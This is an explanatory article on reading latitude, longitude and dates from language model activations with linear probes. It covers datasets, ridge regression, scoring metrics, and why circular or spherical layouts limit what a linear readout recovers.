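# Reading world coordinates from neural networks with linear probes, and recovering curved structure

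## What it means to read a position from a network's activations

A linear probe is a regression that predicts a fact about the world from the numbers inside a neural network. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, use probes to find out what information a network holds and at which stage of its calculation. They often probe for position, such as the latitude and longitude of a city, the square of a piece on a game board, or the date of an event. Linear probes work well when the network's internal layout of positions is flat, but they can fail or mislead when the layout bends into a circle, a sphere or a crumpled sheet. Recovering those shapes takes other methods.

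### From a place name to a latitude

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using constants learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the resulting list. The list a layer produces for a given input is the network's activation at that layer. This list is a vector, so we can think of an activation as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries.

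Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets its own vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

Llama 2-7b, an open language model from 2023, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) fed this model bare place names such as "Lake of the Ozarks" and recorded the residual stream vector at the last token of the name, the first position where the vector can reflect the whole name. Modell collected these vectors for 17,381 places in the mainland United States, all with known coordinates.

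A linear probe for latitude is then a formula of the plainest kind:

latitude ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆

Here the x's are the activation, and the w's and b are the probe. Regression chooses the w's and b so that the formula comes close to the true latitude for some of the places, and the remaining places are used to test it. The network's own constants don't change. A second formula does the same for longitude. For the Lake of the Ozarks in Missouri, a good pair of probes should return roughly 38 degrees north and 93 degrees west. The w's define a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

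The place data come from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), in which Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes like this to the Llama 2 models. Their linear probe for the 7b model reached an R² of 0.80 on American places outside the probe's training data. R² is the share of a target's variance that a prediction explains. An R² of 1 means the prediction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average.

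Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models contain a coherent representation of the world or just surface correlations. They consider the answer critical for reasoning about the robustness, fairness and safety of AI systems. Modell describes more specific uses, such as finding out how networks count or what biological models have learned about evolutionary relationships, but warns that people could also use such tools to get around a model's safety guardrails.

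Decoding a quantity does not show that the network uses it, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out. An activation might encode latitude without that affecting the model's output. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about a stored quantity on six levels. At the first level, the quantity leaves some statistical trace in the activation. At the second, a stated class of decoders can read it accurately. At the third, researchers have identified the directions that carry it. At the fourth, they can substitute a reconstruction without disturbing the model's behaviour. At the fifth, changing the quantity changes the behaviour by the expected route. At the sixth, the account predicts the results of interventions that were not used to build it. A good probe score by itself supports claims only up to the second level.

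### Lines, circles and spheres

As a concept such as time or location varies, the activation traces out a curve, a surface or some higher-dimensional shape, which researchers call the representation manifold. Modell defines it with a set of values z (a line for time, a plane or a sphere for location) and a continuous map φ that sends each value to its own point φ(z) in activation space. The manifold is the collection of all these points.

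Two kinds of dimension describe such a shape. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. The other is the dimension of its spanning subspace, the smallest linear subspace that contains the whole shape once its average is shifted to the origin. For a straight line, both are one. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, since a single angle specifies a point, but it spans a two-dimensional plane. The surface of a sphere has intrinsic dimension two and spans three dimensions. A coil spring, treated as a curve, has intrinsic dimension one and also spans three dimensions.

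The gap between the two numbers matters for probing. A linear probe on a manifold computes w·φ(z), and each choice of w gives a different function of the position z. The dimension of the spanning subspace is the number of independent functions of z, not counting constants, that linear probes can read. If the manifold is a straight line, they can read only z itself, rescaled or shifted. If it is the parabola φ(z) = (z, z²), they can read both z and z², even though the curve is still one-dimensional.

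Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a working hypothesis for why networks bend their representations. Much of what one layer does to the output of another is linear, so a layout that bends through more dimensions makes more functions of a concept available to the next layer in a single step. The American places in Llama 2-7b fit this hypothesis. Their map has two intrinsic dimensions but spreads through many more, and Modell found that a linear probe could read many functions of location besides latitude and longitude, including some that roughly pick out single states. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports curved shapes for other smoothly varying concepts, including temperature and colour.

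An activation also holds more than a location. The vector for "Lake of the Ozarks" presumably carries the fact that the thing is a lake, and that the text is English, and much else. Superposition is the storage of many concepts in one activation vector as a sum of their separate representations:

x = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + φ₃(z₃) + …

A probe for location therefore reads the location manifold added to everything else the activation represents. It can still work if it responds strongly to location and hardly at all to the rest. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes this condition exact for concepts that each occupy one direction. Let aⱼ be the direction that stores concept j, zⱼ its value, and bᵢ the probe for concept i. The probe returns the sum over all j of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ). Every term other than the i-th is interference, so bᵢ has to be nearly perpendicular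 to the storage directions of the other concepts. The storage directions need not be perpendicular to one another, although people often assume they must be.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers usually expect linear probes to work because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts as directions in activation space. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong version, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative. Finding many directions is poor evidence that a network has no other kind of feature, particularly when the tools can only find directions.

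The word "linear" also causes some confusion. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe the linear representation hypothesis as historically making two claims: every representation lies along a line, and an activation is a sum of a few such representations. They dispute the first claim, citing circular layouts for days and months. Chris Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that what matters is that representations combine by addition and that a concept's vector is longer when the concept is more intensely present. He said one-dimensionality was never the important part. A circle can satisfy both of Olah's conditions. Engels and colleagues agree, and call their circles linear because each lies in a small linear subspace, but also nonlinear because that subspace has more than one dimension.

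Garg and colleagues divide the hypothesis differently, into storing concepts linearly and reading them linearly, and prove that linear reading requires more neurons. When at most k concepts out of a large set are present in any one input, the number of neurons must grow like k², ignoring logarithmic factors, for linear probes to read all the concepts. Growth like k is enough for nonlinear decoders. So a network could store all the concepts as a sum of directions, and a linear probe could still fail to read them.

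### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

A report of a "nonlinear representation" can therefore describe quite different situations, and a method that deals with one may be useless for another.

Sometimes the coordinate is a nonlinear function of the activations. Suppose a network arranges the hours of the day around a circle, so that the activation contains cos θ and sin θ for an angle θ. A linear probe can read the cosine and sine exactly but not the angle, because the angle climbs steadily to 360 degrees and then drops back to zero, whereas any linear function on a circle rises and falls in a single smooth wave. The activation still determines the hour, so it can be enough to train the probe to predict the sine and cosine, then apply an arctangent to recover the hour.

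At other times "nonlinear" means that the manifold is curved, although it lies in a small linear subspace. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from activations, uses the term this way. Its nonlinear manifolds look flat in any small patch but are not flat subspaces as a whole, and the circle of hours is an example of this kind of shape. A linear probe can still read a coordinate from a curved manifold, as with the parabola, where z is the position along one axis. On a sphere, height above the plane of the equator and the two horizontal coordinates are linear functions of position in three-dimensional space, but latitude and longitude are not. The LessWrong post *there is a globe in your llm* describes a linear readout from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that places landmarks on a globe with an average error of 535 miles, measured through the Earth.

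When a representation is curved, a linear probe may be unreliable outside the range it was fitted on. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives a numerical example in which the mean of a language model's predicted distribution can be decoded locally, even though the representation as a whole curves substantially.

Information is hardest to read when no linear subspace isolates it. Shi and colleagues give a nearly minimal example. Two independent yes-or-no facts, f₁ and f₂, each true with a small probability p, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, so the only available direction carries both. The best linear prediction of f₁ from h has an R² of exactly one half, however small p is, because half the variance of h comes from f₂. A piecewise-linear decoder with one bend does far better. It estimates f₁ as h when h is positive and as zero otherwise, and f₂ as −h when h is negative and as zero otherwise,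 so it errs only when both facts are true. Its R² for each fact is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 when p is 0.01. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

Trained networks can also keep items apart by magnitude instead of direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small networks that store the items of a sequence this way, which is a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. Larger networks in the same study did use linear subspaces, so the result doesn't show that large language models generally work this way.

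### Why a researcher would flatten the world

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on geometry problems about 5,075 real cities, then probed them for the cities' coordinates. Early versions of the project used spherical coordinates, but Park switched to a plane with longitude and latitude as its axes. Park explains in an appendix that a flat world allows clean linear probing, whereas "extracting nonlinear manifold structure remains an open challenge". Park also dropped spherical coordinates because a network has to build its own layout from a random starting arrangement of cities, so there is no particular reason to expect its internal layout to be a plane or a sphere just because the world it is trained on has that shape.

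That "open challenge" covers problems of very different difficulty. Park cites two papers for it, one by Engels and colleagues and one by Csordás and colleagues. In the circles that Engels and colleagues describe, a linear subspace captures the whole shape, and only reading the angle takes a nonlinear step. In the magnitude codes that Csordás and colleagues describe, no subspace separates one item from another. A globe would belong with the circles. If a network arranged its cities on a sphere, linear probes trained to predict three Cartesian coordinates would recover their positions.

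Researchers often don't know in advance what to train a probe to predict. Park could decode the flat coordinates from most of the networks, but the networks' layouts differed a great deal in directions that the probes ignored. Park took this as a reminder that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

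## Fitting and scoring a linear probe for coordinates

To fit a coordinate probe, a researcher needs a list of things with known positions, access to a network's activations, and an ordinary regression. The procedure has changed little since Gurnee and Tegmark applied it to six datasets in 2023, and much of the later work reuses their data. Nearly all of this work uses open models, because outsiders usually can't see the activations of closed ones.

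### Turning a list of places into a matrix

Gurnee and Tegmark built three datasets of places and three of dates. The world set comes from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. They dropped any place whose article had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, since a network may never have learned where an obscure place is. The American set adds counties, zip codes and colleges, and the New York set comes from the city government's list of places such as schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The dates are the death years of historical figures between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the release dates of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

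Any such list has biases. This one leans towards the English-speaking world and includes many more railway stations in Britain than in any other country, which a probe could exploit. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, probed networks for where photographs were taken. Their photographs clustered in the big cities of Europe and North America, so they divided the globe into cells and kept at most five images per cell from each source.

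The wording of the names also matters. About a quarter of the world place names ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote such names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that they weren't probing a token that names a state. For songs and books with generic titles, they put the creator's name before the title.

The researcher then runs each name through the network, alone or inside a prompt, and saves the residual stream vector from every layer at the name's last token. Earlier work on factual recall had found that language models tend to gather information about a subject at that token. Most names need this gathering because they are split into several tokens. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) found this for 97% of the names in two of these datasets, using Pythia, a family of open models from 2023.

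The result for each layer is a matrix A with one row per place and one column per activation entry. For the world places in Llama-2-7b, A has 39,585 rows and 4,096 columns. A second matrix, Y, holds the true latitudes and longitudes in two columns.

Testing requires setting aside some of the rows, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training places closely by memorising their quirks, which becomes apparent only on new places. Gurnee and Tegmark tested on 20% of each dataset, while Modell reused two of those datasets and tested on half of each. Random assignment isn't enough when some items are near-copies of others. Two buildings of New York University, for example, have almost the same location and name, so Gurnee and Tegmark kept all the buildings in each complex on the same side of the split. They did the same with the works of each artist or author.

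When there are very few items, researchers can hold out one at a time for testing. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, probed for the positions of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky, using 25 prompts for each. They left out all 25 prompts for one object, fitted the probe on the other 187 objects, predicted the missing object's position, and repeated this for every object.

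With a random split, most test places have other places from the same country in the training data. Holding out a whole country (a block holdout) is a much harder test.

### The ridge penalty

Ordinary least squares chooses the weights W that make the squared error on the training places as small as possible. With thousands of weights this goes wrong in a predictable way. Activations hardly vary at all in some directions, and least squares can put enormous weights on those directions to fit accidents in the training data. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a charge for large weights. It minimises

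‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the first term is the sum of squared errors, the second is the sum of squared weights times a constant λ, and λ is greater than zero. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives (AᵀA + λI)W = AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix, and so

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

The formula needs no iterative training, and the λI term guarantees that the inverse exists even when there are fewer places than columns. The formula has no constant term, so in practice researchers first subtract the training averages from A and Y, or fit an intercept separately.

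Along a principal direction of the activations in which the training data have a total squared spread of s², ridge multiplies the least-squares weight by s²/(s² + λ). The weight keeps 90% of its size if s² is nine times λ, but only 10% if s² is a ninth of λ. A ridge probe therefore relies more on directions in which the activations vary a lot, and it will tend to miss a coordinate that the network represents with little variation.

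A λ near zero brings back overfitting, and a huge λ makes the probe predict the average location for everything. Gurnee and Tegmark, Locatelli and colleagues, and Barenholtz all chose it by leave-one-out cross-validation within the training set: fit the probe without one training place, predict that place, repeat for every place, and keep the λ with the smallest total error. This sounds like tens of thousands of regressions, but ridge has a shortcut. The error on place i when the probe has not seen it equals

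(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢᵢ)

where ŷᵢ is the prediction of the probe fitted on everything, and hᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of A(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀ. One fit per candidate λ is enough. Barenholtz tried 29 values between 0.01 and 100,000. A fixed penalty can also work, and *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) used λ = 100 to read the locations of Manhattan intersections. But the right value depends on the scale of the activations, so it doesn't carry over from one network to another.

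Researchers must also choose which layer to probe, and one who tries 80 layers and reports the best test score will overstate how well coordinates can be read from the network. Gurnee and Tegmark reported results for every layer and made their detailed comparisons at a fixed 60% of the network's depth. Barenholtz chose the layer using validation data taken from the training set, which gave layer 24 of 32 for the places in Llama-2-7b.

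### Four ways to score a map

With ȳ for the average of the true values, the formula for R² is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

R² can be negative on held-out data if the probe's squared error is larger than the squared error from always predicting the average. For places, researchers usually average the R² for latitude and the R² for longitude.

A probe with a high R² can still make large errors. The root-mean-square error is the standard deviation of the target times √(1 − R²). If the longitudes in a world dataset have a standard deviation of 70°, an R² of 0.90 leaves an error of 70° × √0.10, or about 22°. At the equator this is about 2,500 km, roughly the distance from London to Moscow. Raising R² to 0.95 only reduces the error to about 16°.

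The same formula makes scores hard to compare across datasets. An error of 7° gives an R² of 0.99 on that world map, but 0.78 on a national map with a standard deviation of 15°. Within a single city, a probe that is off by a few kilometres can score close to zero. Computing R² in degrees also exaggerates errors across the 180th meridian, where a prediction of 179° west for a place at 179° east counts as an error of 358°, although the two longitudes are only 2° apart.

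Spearman's rank correlation measures only how well the probe orders the places from south to north or from west to east. Stretching or squashing the map along either direction doesn't change that order, so the correlation can be high even when R² is poor.

Gurnee and Tegmark also defined a proximity error. For a given place, it is the fraction of places whose predictions are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. A perfect score is 0, and chance gives 0.5. They wanted a measure that adjusts to local density, since a 500 km miss matters much more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

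The median distance between predicted and true locations, in kilometres, is the easiest score to picture. It describes the error of a typical prediction, and a few very large errors barely affect it, though they can dominate R².

These measures can rank the same probes differently. Barenholtz compared Pythia-2.8B with a set of fixed vectors, one for each Wikipedia article, made without a language model. R² was nearly the same, at 0.77 for latitude and 0.81 for longitude with Pythia and 0.79 for both with the fixed vectors. But the median error was 1,192 km for Pythia and 2,448 km for the fixed vectors, so Pythia must also have made some very large errors to have a similar R². In Gurnee and Tegmark's results, R² for world places rose from 0.881 to 0.911 between the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, while the proximity error, averaged over countries, was 0.071 for both.

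On a world map, R² also mostly measures whether the probe gets the country right. Barenholtz scored a predictor that was given each place's true country and returned the average coordinates of that country's training places. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any language model in the study. R² alone therefore gives little information about accuracy within a country, so papers should also report the error as a distance.

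### What the Llama-2 probes found

Gurnee and Tegmark probed three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and six Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion. For Llama-2 they also fitted nonlinear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer of 256 units. If a model encoded location in a curved form that a linear probe couldn't read, a nonlinear probe should score higher. The table gives R² on held-out items at 60% depth.

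| Dataset | Items | 7b, linear | 7b, nonlinear | 70b, linear | 70b, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| American places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
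| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Counting the 13b model, the nonlinear probe scored higher than the linear one in nine of 18 comparisons, never by more than 0.02, and lower in the other nine, once by almost 0.1. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, or at the very least that a linear probe can decode them. The second claim is safer, because the lower scores suggest that the nonlinear probes were overfitting. If so, the results don't rule out some curvature that a better-trained probe would detect. The world map is the only dataset where the nonlinear probe scored higher at all three model sizes, though only slightly.

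R² rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It also rose with model size. Llama-2 scored much higher than Pythia, which Gurnee and Tegmark attributed to its larger training set of two trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion. Barenholtz's probes of Llama-2-7b closely reproduced the main published scores, with an R² of 0.87 on world places (published as 0.88) and 0.78 on historical figures (0.79).

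The probes score poorly on New York. Gurnee and Tegmark expected this because most of the entries are obscure, but they found that the largest model gained the most and suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg (2026) casts doubt on this in *How High Is 0.6?*, which predicts the same coordinates from only the spelling of the names, using counts of short letter sequences, and gets an R² of 0.33. The 70b model's 0.36 is within the margin of error of that score, and the 7b model's 0.22 is below it. Many New York entries contain a borough name or a number, and the probe may have been reading only those.

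A probe can score fairly well even on an untrained network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, a probe predicted the latitude of held-out Manhattan intersections with an R² of 0.988, but the same probe on a network with random weights still got 0.534. An R² of 0.5 might therefore be strong evidence that a network has learned coordinates or no evidence at all, depending on how much location information its inputs already contain.

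To test whether the probes were just memorising, Gurnee and Tegmark projected the activations onto their top k principal components, the k directions in which the activations vary most, and fitted probes with only k weights per coordinate. As k grew, rank correlation rose much faster than R². Their explanation is that the network keeps location among its dozen or so most prominent directions, which is enough to get the order of the places right, but the probe needs many more weights to convert the network's layout into degrees. The very top components mostly separated types of entity, so two or three would not be enough. Barenholtz found that probes on 300 components of Llama-2-7b's activations did nearly as well as probes on all 4,096 entries, with an R² of 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, against 0.88 for both.

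### When the prompt matters

Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking Llama-2 for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name, or hinting that the place was in New York, made little or no difference to the probe's score. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score more than they expected, and writing the name in capitals lowered it somewhat. The score clearly improved only for headlines, when they added a full stop and probed that instead of the last word.

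They had reason to expect robustness because the model processes text from left to right. At the end of "Lake of the Ozarks", it has no access to the text that follows, so training should favor making many kinds of facts about the lake available there in case they are useful later.

Later studies found that prompts had much larger effects. Locatelli and colleagues gave photographs to models that take both images and text, including Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Without any text, the location signal faded in Gemma's later layers until R² was negative in some cases. Telling the models to guess the photograph's coordinates made the signal drop far less in Gemma and raised the R² for famous landmarks in Qwen2.5-VL to as much as 0.88. In the night-sky study, the top eight principal components encoded the position of X under prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", but held almost no information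 about it under general prompts such as "the temperature of X is".

The difference may come from where the activation is read. Gurnee and Tegmark read it at the last token of the name, before the model has anything to answer. Berdnikov and Liokumovich read it at the end of the prompt, usually a word or more after the name, where the model is about to produce a neighbouring object and presumably uses the named object's location to do so. The first approach measures the location information available by default, while the second measures what the model retrieves for the task. Both measurements are useful, but a study that reports only one can't be used to infer the other.

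### Smaller, larger and newer models

Two years before the Llama-2 study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019, for the coordinates of 3,527 cities. The linear probes had average errors of 3,077 to 4,498 km. Control probes trained on shuffled coordinates missed by about 7,000 km, so the activations held some information about location, but not much. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, did about as well as the language models.

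Gurnee and Tegmark attributed Liétard and colleagues' poor results to the size of the models, the largest of which had about 345 million parameters. Size is probably only part of the explanation. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) ran Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset through many families of models and recovered recognisable world maps from even the tiny ones. BERT-Large, one of the models Liétard and colleagues had tested, did as well as a Pythia model three times its size. Godey and colleagues had about 31,600 training places, compared with about 2,800 for Liétard and colleagues, who had set their regression penalty more or less arbitrarily. The choice of metric also exaggerates the contrast, because an R² of 0.90 sounds much better than an average error of 3,000 km. In the worked example above, an R² of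 0.90 left an error of 2,500 km in longitude alone.

In nearly every model family that Godey and colleagues tested, though, R² rose consistently with the number of parameters. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more weights to fit, so they checked whether this explained the gain. When they joined each vector to a copy of itself, which adds columns without adding information, the scores got slightly worse. The best layer was generally the last one, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had seen scores level off from the middle layers onwards.

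Errors shrank on every continent as the Pythia models grew, but faster in some countries than in others, so the relative gap widened. The probes were least accurate in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Accuracy correlated mildly with how often a country's name appears in the training text, but not with a place's population.

Locatelli and colleagues probed newer image models without any prompt and found R² values of up to 0.8 for landmarks and street scenes. Across all kinds of photograph, the average R² was above 0.4 for the larger models trained on both text and images, but mostly below 0.3 for models trained on images alone. DINOv2-giant, an image-only model with a billion parameters, scored lower than the much smaller CLIP-base, which was trained on captioned images. Much of a network's geographic information seems to come from text, even when the input is a photograph.

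It is still unclear whether recent models have the city maps that Gurnee and Tegmark hoped for. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three small recent models locations in Los Angeles and London and asked for descriptions of the surroundings. Before any extra training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B matched the real descriptions less well than descriptions picked at random from elsewhere in the data did, and Gemma-4-12B did only slightly better. The random descriptions were hard to beat because they came from real Airbnb listings and so had the style and vocabulary that the scoring rewards. *GPSBench* (2026), which questions models instead of probing them, found sound knowledge at a coarse scale but not the detail needed to match coordinates to cities. When given a town's name and latitude and asked for the longitude,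 models were right 8.3% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 12.4% of the time.

A model can give accurate coordinates even when a linear probe recovers them poorly. Berdnikov and Liokumovich probed seven open models with between 32 and 235 billion parameters for positions in the night sky. In six of them, the best probes on a handful of principal components reached R² values between 0.65 and 0.85, with median errors of 12° to 21°. The probe did much worse on the seventh, gpt-oss-120b. Yet when they asked that model for coordinates and let it reason first, it placed more than 70% of the objects to within 1°.

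## Why flat geometry reads out cleanly and circles and spheres do not

A linear probe can do badly even when a network represents positions well, because the shape of the layout limits which functions of position a linear formula can compute. For simple shapes, a little algebra gives the exact limit.

### What a linear probe can reach

Recall that φ(z) is the point in activation space where a network puts a value z, and call its components φ₁(z), …, φₚ(z). Leave aside everything else in the activation for now. A linear probe with weights w and constant b returns

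w₁φ₁(z) + w₂φ₂(z) + … + wₚφₚ(z) + b

and varying the weights gives every linear combination of the components and a constant, a set that mathematicians call their span. A linear probe recovers a target f(z) exactly if f lies in the span. If f lies outside it, least squares returns the nearest function inside, and the R² of that function is a limit that more training data can't get past.

Real activations also encode things other than z, so x = φ(z) + η, where η is everything else in the activation. If η has the same mean for every z, it adds noise to the readout but no new functions of z, because averaging the probe's output over all inputs with the same z leaves w·φ(z) plus a constant. Modell uses this step to prove that linear regression on the activations best predicts the functions that make up the manifold's shape. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues,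 2026) proves that the geometry of such an embedding determines which functions are linearly readable from it.

The assumption about η often fails for place names. French place names look French, so the part of the activation that holds spelling or language also varies with location, and a probe can predict location from it even if the model has no internal map. Garg's spelling-only predictor for New York gives an idea of how much information about location such features can carry.

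A flat map meets the condition for both coordinates. It has the form φ(x, y) = c + xu + yv, where c, u and v are fixed vectors and u and v are not parallel. There is therefore a w with w·u = 1 and w·v = 0, and with b = −w·c the probe returns x. Swapping the roles of u and v gives y. The two vectors don't have to be perpendicular or equally long, so a network can stretch, shear or rotate its map and a linear probe can still recover both coordinates. But the probe can read only x, y and their weighted sums from a flat map, so it can't read the distance from Paris or whether a place is in Brazil.

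### The circle

When a network stores a cyclic quantity, such as the hour of the day, as a point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, a linear probe can read the cosine and sine exactly but not the angle θ.

To find out how much of the angle it does recover, let θ run from −π to π with points spread evenly. The cosine doesn't help, since it takes the same value at θ and −θ. The best weight on the sine is the average of θ sin θ divided by the average of sin²θ, which is 1 ÷ ½ = 2, so the best linear prediction is 2 sin θ. The average of θ² is π²/3, and therefore

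R² = 1² / (½ × π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61.

The root-mean-square error is 65°. Points at 30° and 150° have the same sine, so the probe places both at 57°. A point at 180° has a sine of zero, so the probe places it at 0°, on the opposite side of the circle.

Measuring the angle from a different starting point doesn't help, because the label still jumps by a full turn somewhere, and the layout is continuous there. A nonlinear probe can do much better, but a continuous one still has to cover the jump with a very steep slope, and it will be wrong on points near the jump.

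The same problem affects methods that build an axis without regression. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) choose examples from the two extremes of a scale, subtract one set of vectors from the other, and rank everything else along the difference. This makes sense for dates, which have an earliest and a latest, but not for a loop, which has no extremes. They reported extra difficulty with geography, which they attributed to the world being three-dimensional.

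### The sphere

A place with latitude β and longitude θ sits on a globe at

X = cos β cos θ,  Y = cos β sin θ,  Z = sin β.

A linear probe can read these three numbers from a globe exactly, but it gets much closer to latitude than to longitude.

Take points spread evenly over the surface. Most of them are at low and middle latitudes, because the circles of latitude shrink towards the poles. The average of β sin β is π/8, the average of sin²β is 1/3, and the average of β² is π²/4 − 2. The best linear prediction of latitude is (3π/8)Z, and

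R² = (π/8)² / (⅓ × (π²/4 − 2)) ≈ 0.99.

The typical error is about 4°. The error is largest at the poles, which the probe places at 67.5° instead of 90°, but few points are there.

For longitude, the average of θY is the average of cos β, which is π/4, times the average of θ sin θ, which is 1. The average of Y² is 1/3 and the average of θ² is π²/3, so

R² = (π/4)² / (⅓ × π²/3) = 9/16 ≈ 0.56.

The typical error is 69°, or about 7,600 km at the equator. The score is lower than for the circle because the meridians converge. The best prediction, 135° × cos β sin θ, depends on latitude as well as longitude. For points at 90° east, it gives a longitude of 135° east on the equator and 67.5° east at 60° north.

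In this example the network stores both latitude and longitude without error, but a researcher who sees 0.99 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude could easily conclude that it stores longitude imprecisely.

### Two islands in Fiji

The Fijian islands Koro and Vanua Balavu are roughly 175 km apart, both at about 17° south. Koro's longitude is 179.4° east and Vanua Balavu's is 178.95° west. Longitude usually runs from −180° to 180°, as it does in *Optimal Quantization on Spherical Surfaces* (2025), so the islands' longitude labels differ by 358°.

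On a globe, the two islands have nearly the same X, Y and Z, so any linear probe with moderate weights gives them nearly the same longitude. The best probe for evenly spread points puts both in the South Atlantic at about 20° south, with Koro at 1° east and Vanua Balavu at 2° west.

The labels cause this problem. If the network used a flat map with longitude as one axis, the probe would read both labels correctly, but the network would have placed two neighbouring islands at opposite edges of the map. Researchers can use this difference to tell the two layouts apart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich rejected a flat chart of the night sky partly because they found no trace in the activations of the jump that such a chart must contain.

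The same choice arises for networks that take coordinates as input. *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (2026) measures how such networks distort small neighbourhoods of the map. It includes neighbourhoods that cross the 180th meridian for SINR and SatCLIP, whose outputs are continuous there, and excludes them for three other networks.

The loss is much smaller for real cities, because the 180th meridian runs through the Pacific. Few large cities lie in the 80-degree gap between 155° east and 125° west (Auckland and Honolulu are among the exceptions). If cities were spread evenly along the other 280 degrees of a circle, the best linear R² for longitude would be 0.89, compared with 0.61 for the full circle. Over half the circle it would be 0.99, and over 60 degrees, about the width of the mainland United States, it would be above 0.999. A small patch of a curved layout is nearly flat,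 so a probe fitted to one country gives very little evidence about the shape of the whole.

This makes world scores of around 0.9, like the ones Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2, hard to interpret, because either a clean globe or a slightly noisy flat map could produce them. Only the few places near the seam would distinguish the two, and they hardly affect R².

### A good score doesn't prove a flat layout

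The span condition requires only that the coordinate be in the span, whatever else the span contains, so a high R² isn't evidence that the layout is flat.

Go back to the circle, and suppose the activation also contains waves that go round twice, three times and so on: cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ. The layout is still a closed loop with an intrinsic dimension of one, but it now winds through more dimensions. The angle can be written as

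θ = 2(sin θ − ½ sin 2θ + ⅓ sin 3θ − …)

and the n-th term accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance. With two waves the best linear R² is 0.76, with three it is 0.83, and with ten it is 0.94. So a researcher could get 0.94 on a closed loop and take it for a line. Most of the remaining error would be near the seam.

These figures assume no noise. The n-th term must have a fixed size, so if the network stores that wave faintly, the probe has to amplify it, along with any noise. Ridge regression discourages this by penalizing large weights, and in practice a probe will benefit from only some of the waves in the activation.

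The American places in Llama-2-7b are a real example. Modell found linearly readable functions that pick out single states. This rules out a flat sheet, on which every such function is a tilted plane that keeps rising in one direction. In the same model's activations for songs, films and books, a probe could read functions that roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out works. This would not be possible on a straight timeline either.

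Part of this bending may be a separate record of which state a place is in. Because the state is a function of location, a flat map plus a record of each place's state is algebraically the same as a single bent map. Whether to call that one representation or two depends on how the network uses it.

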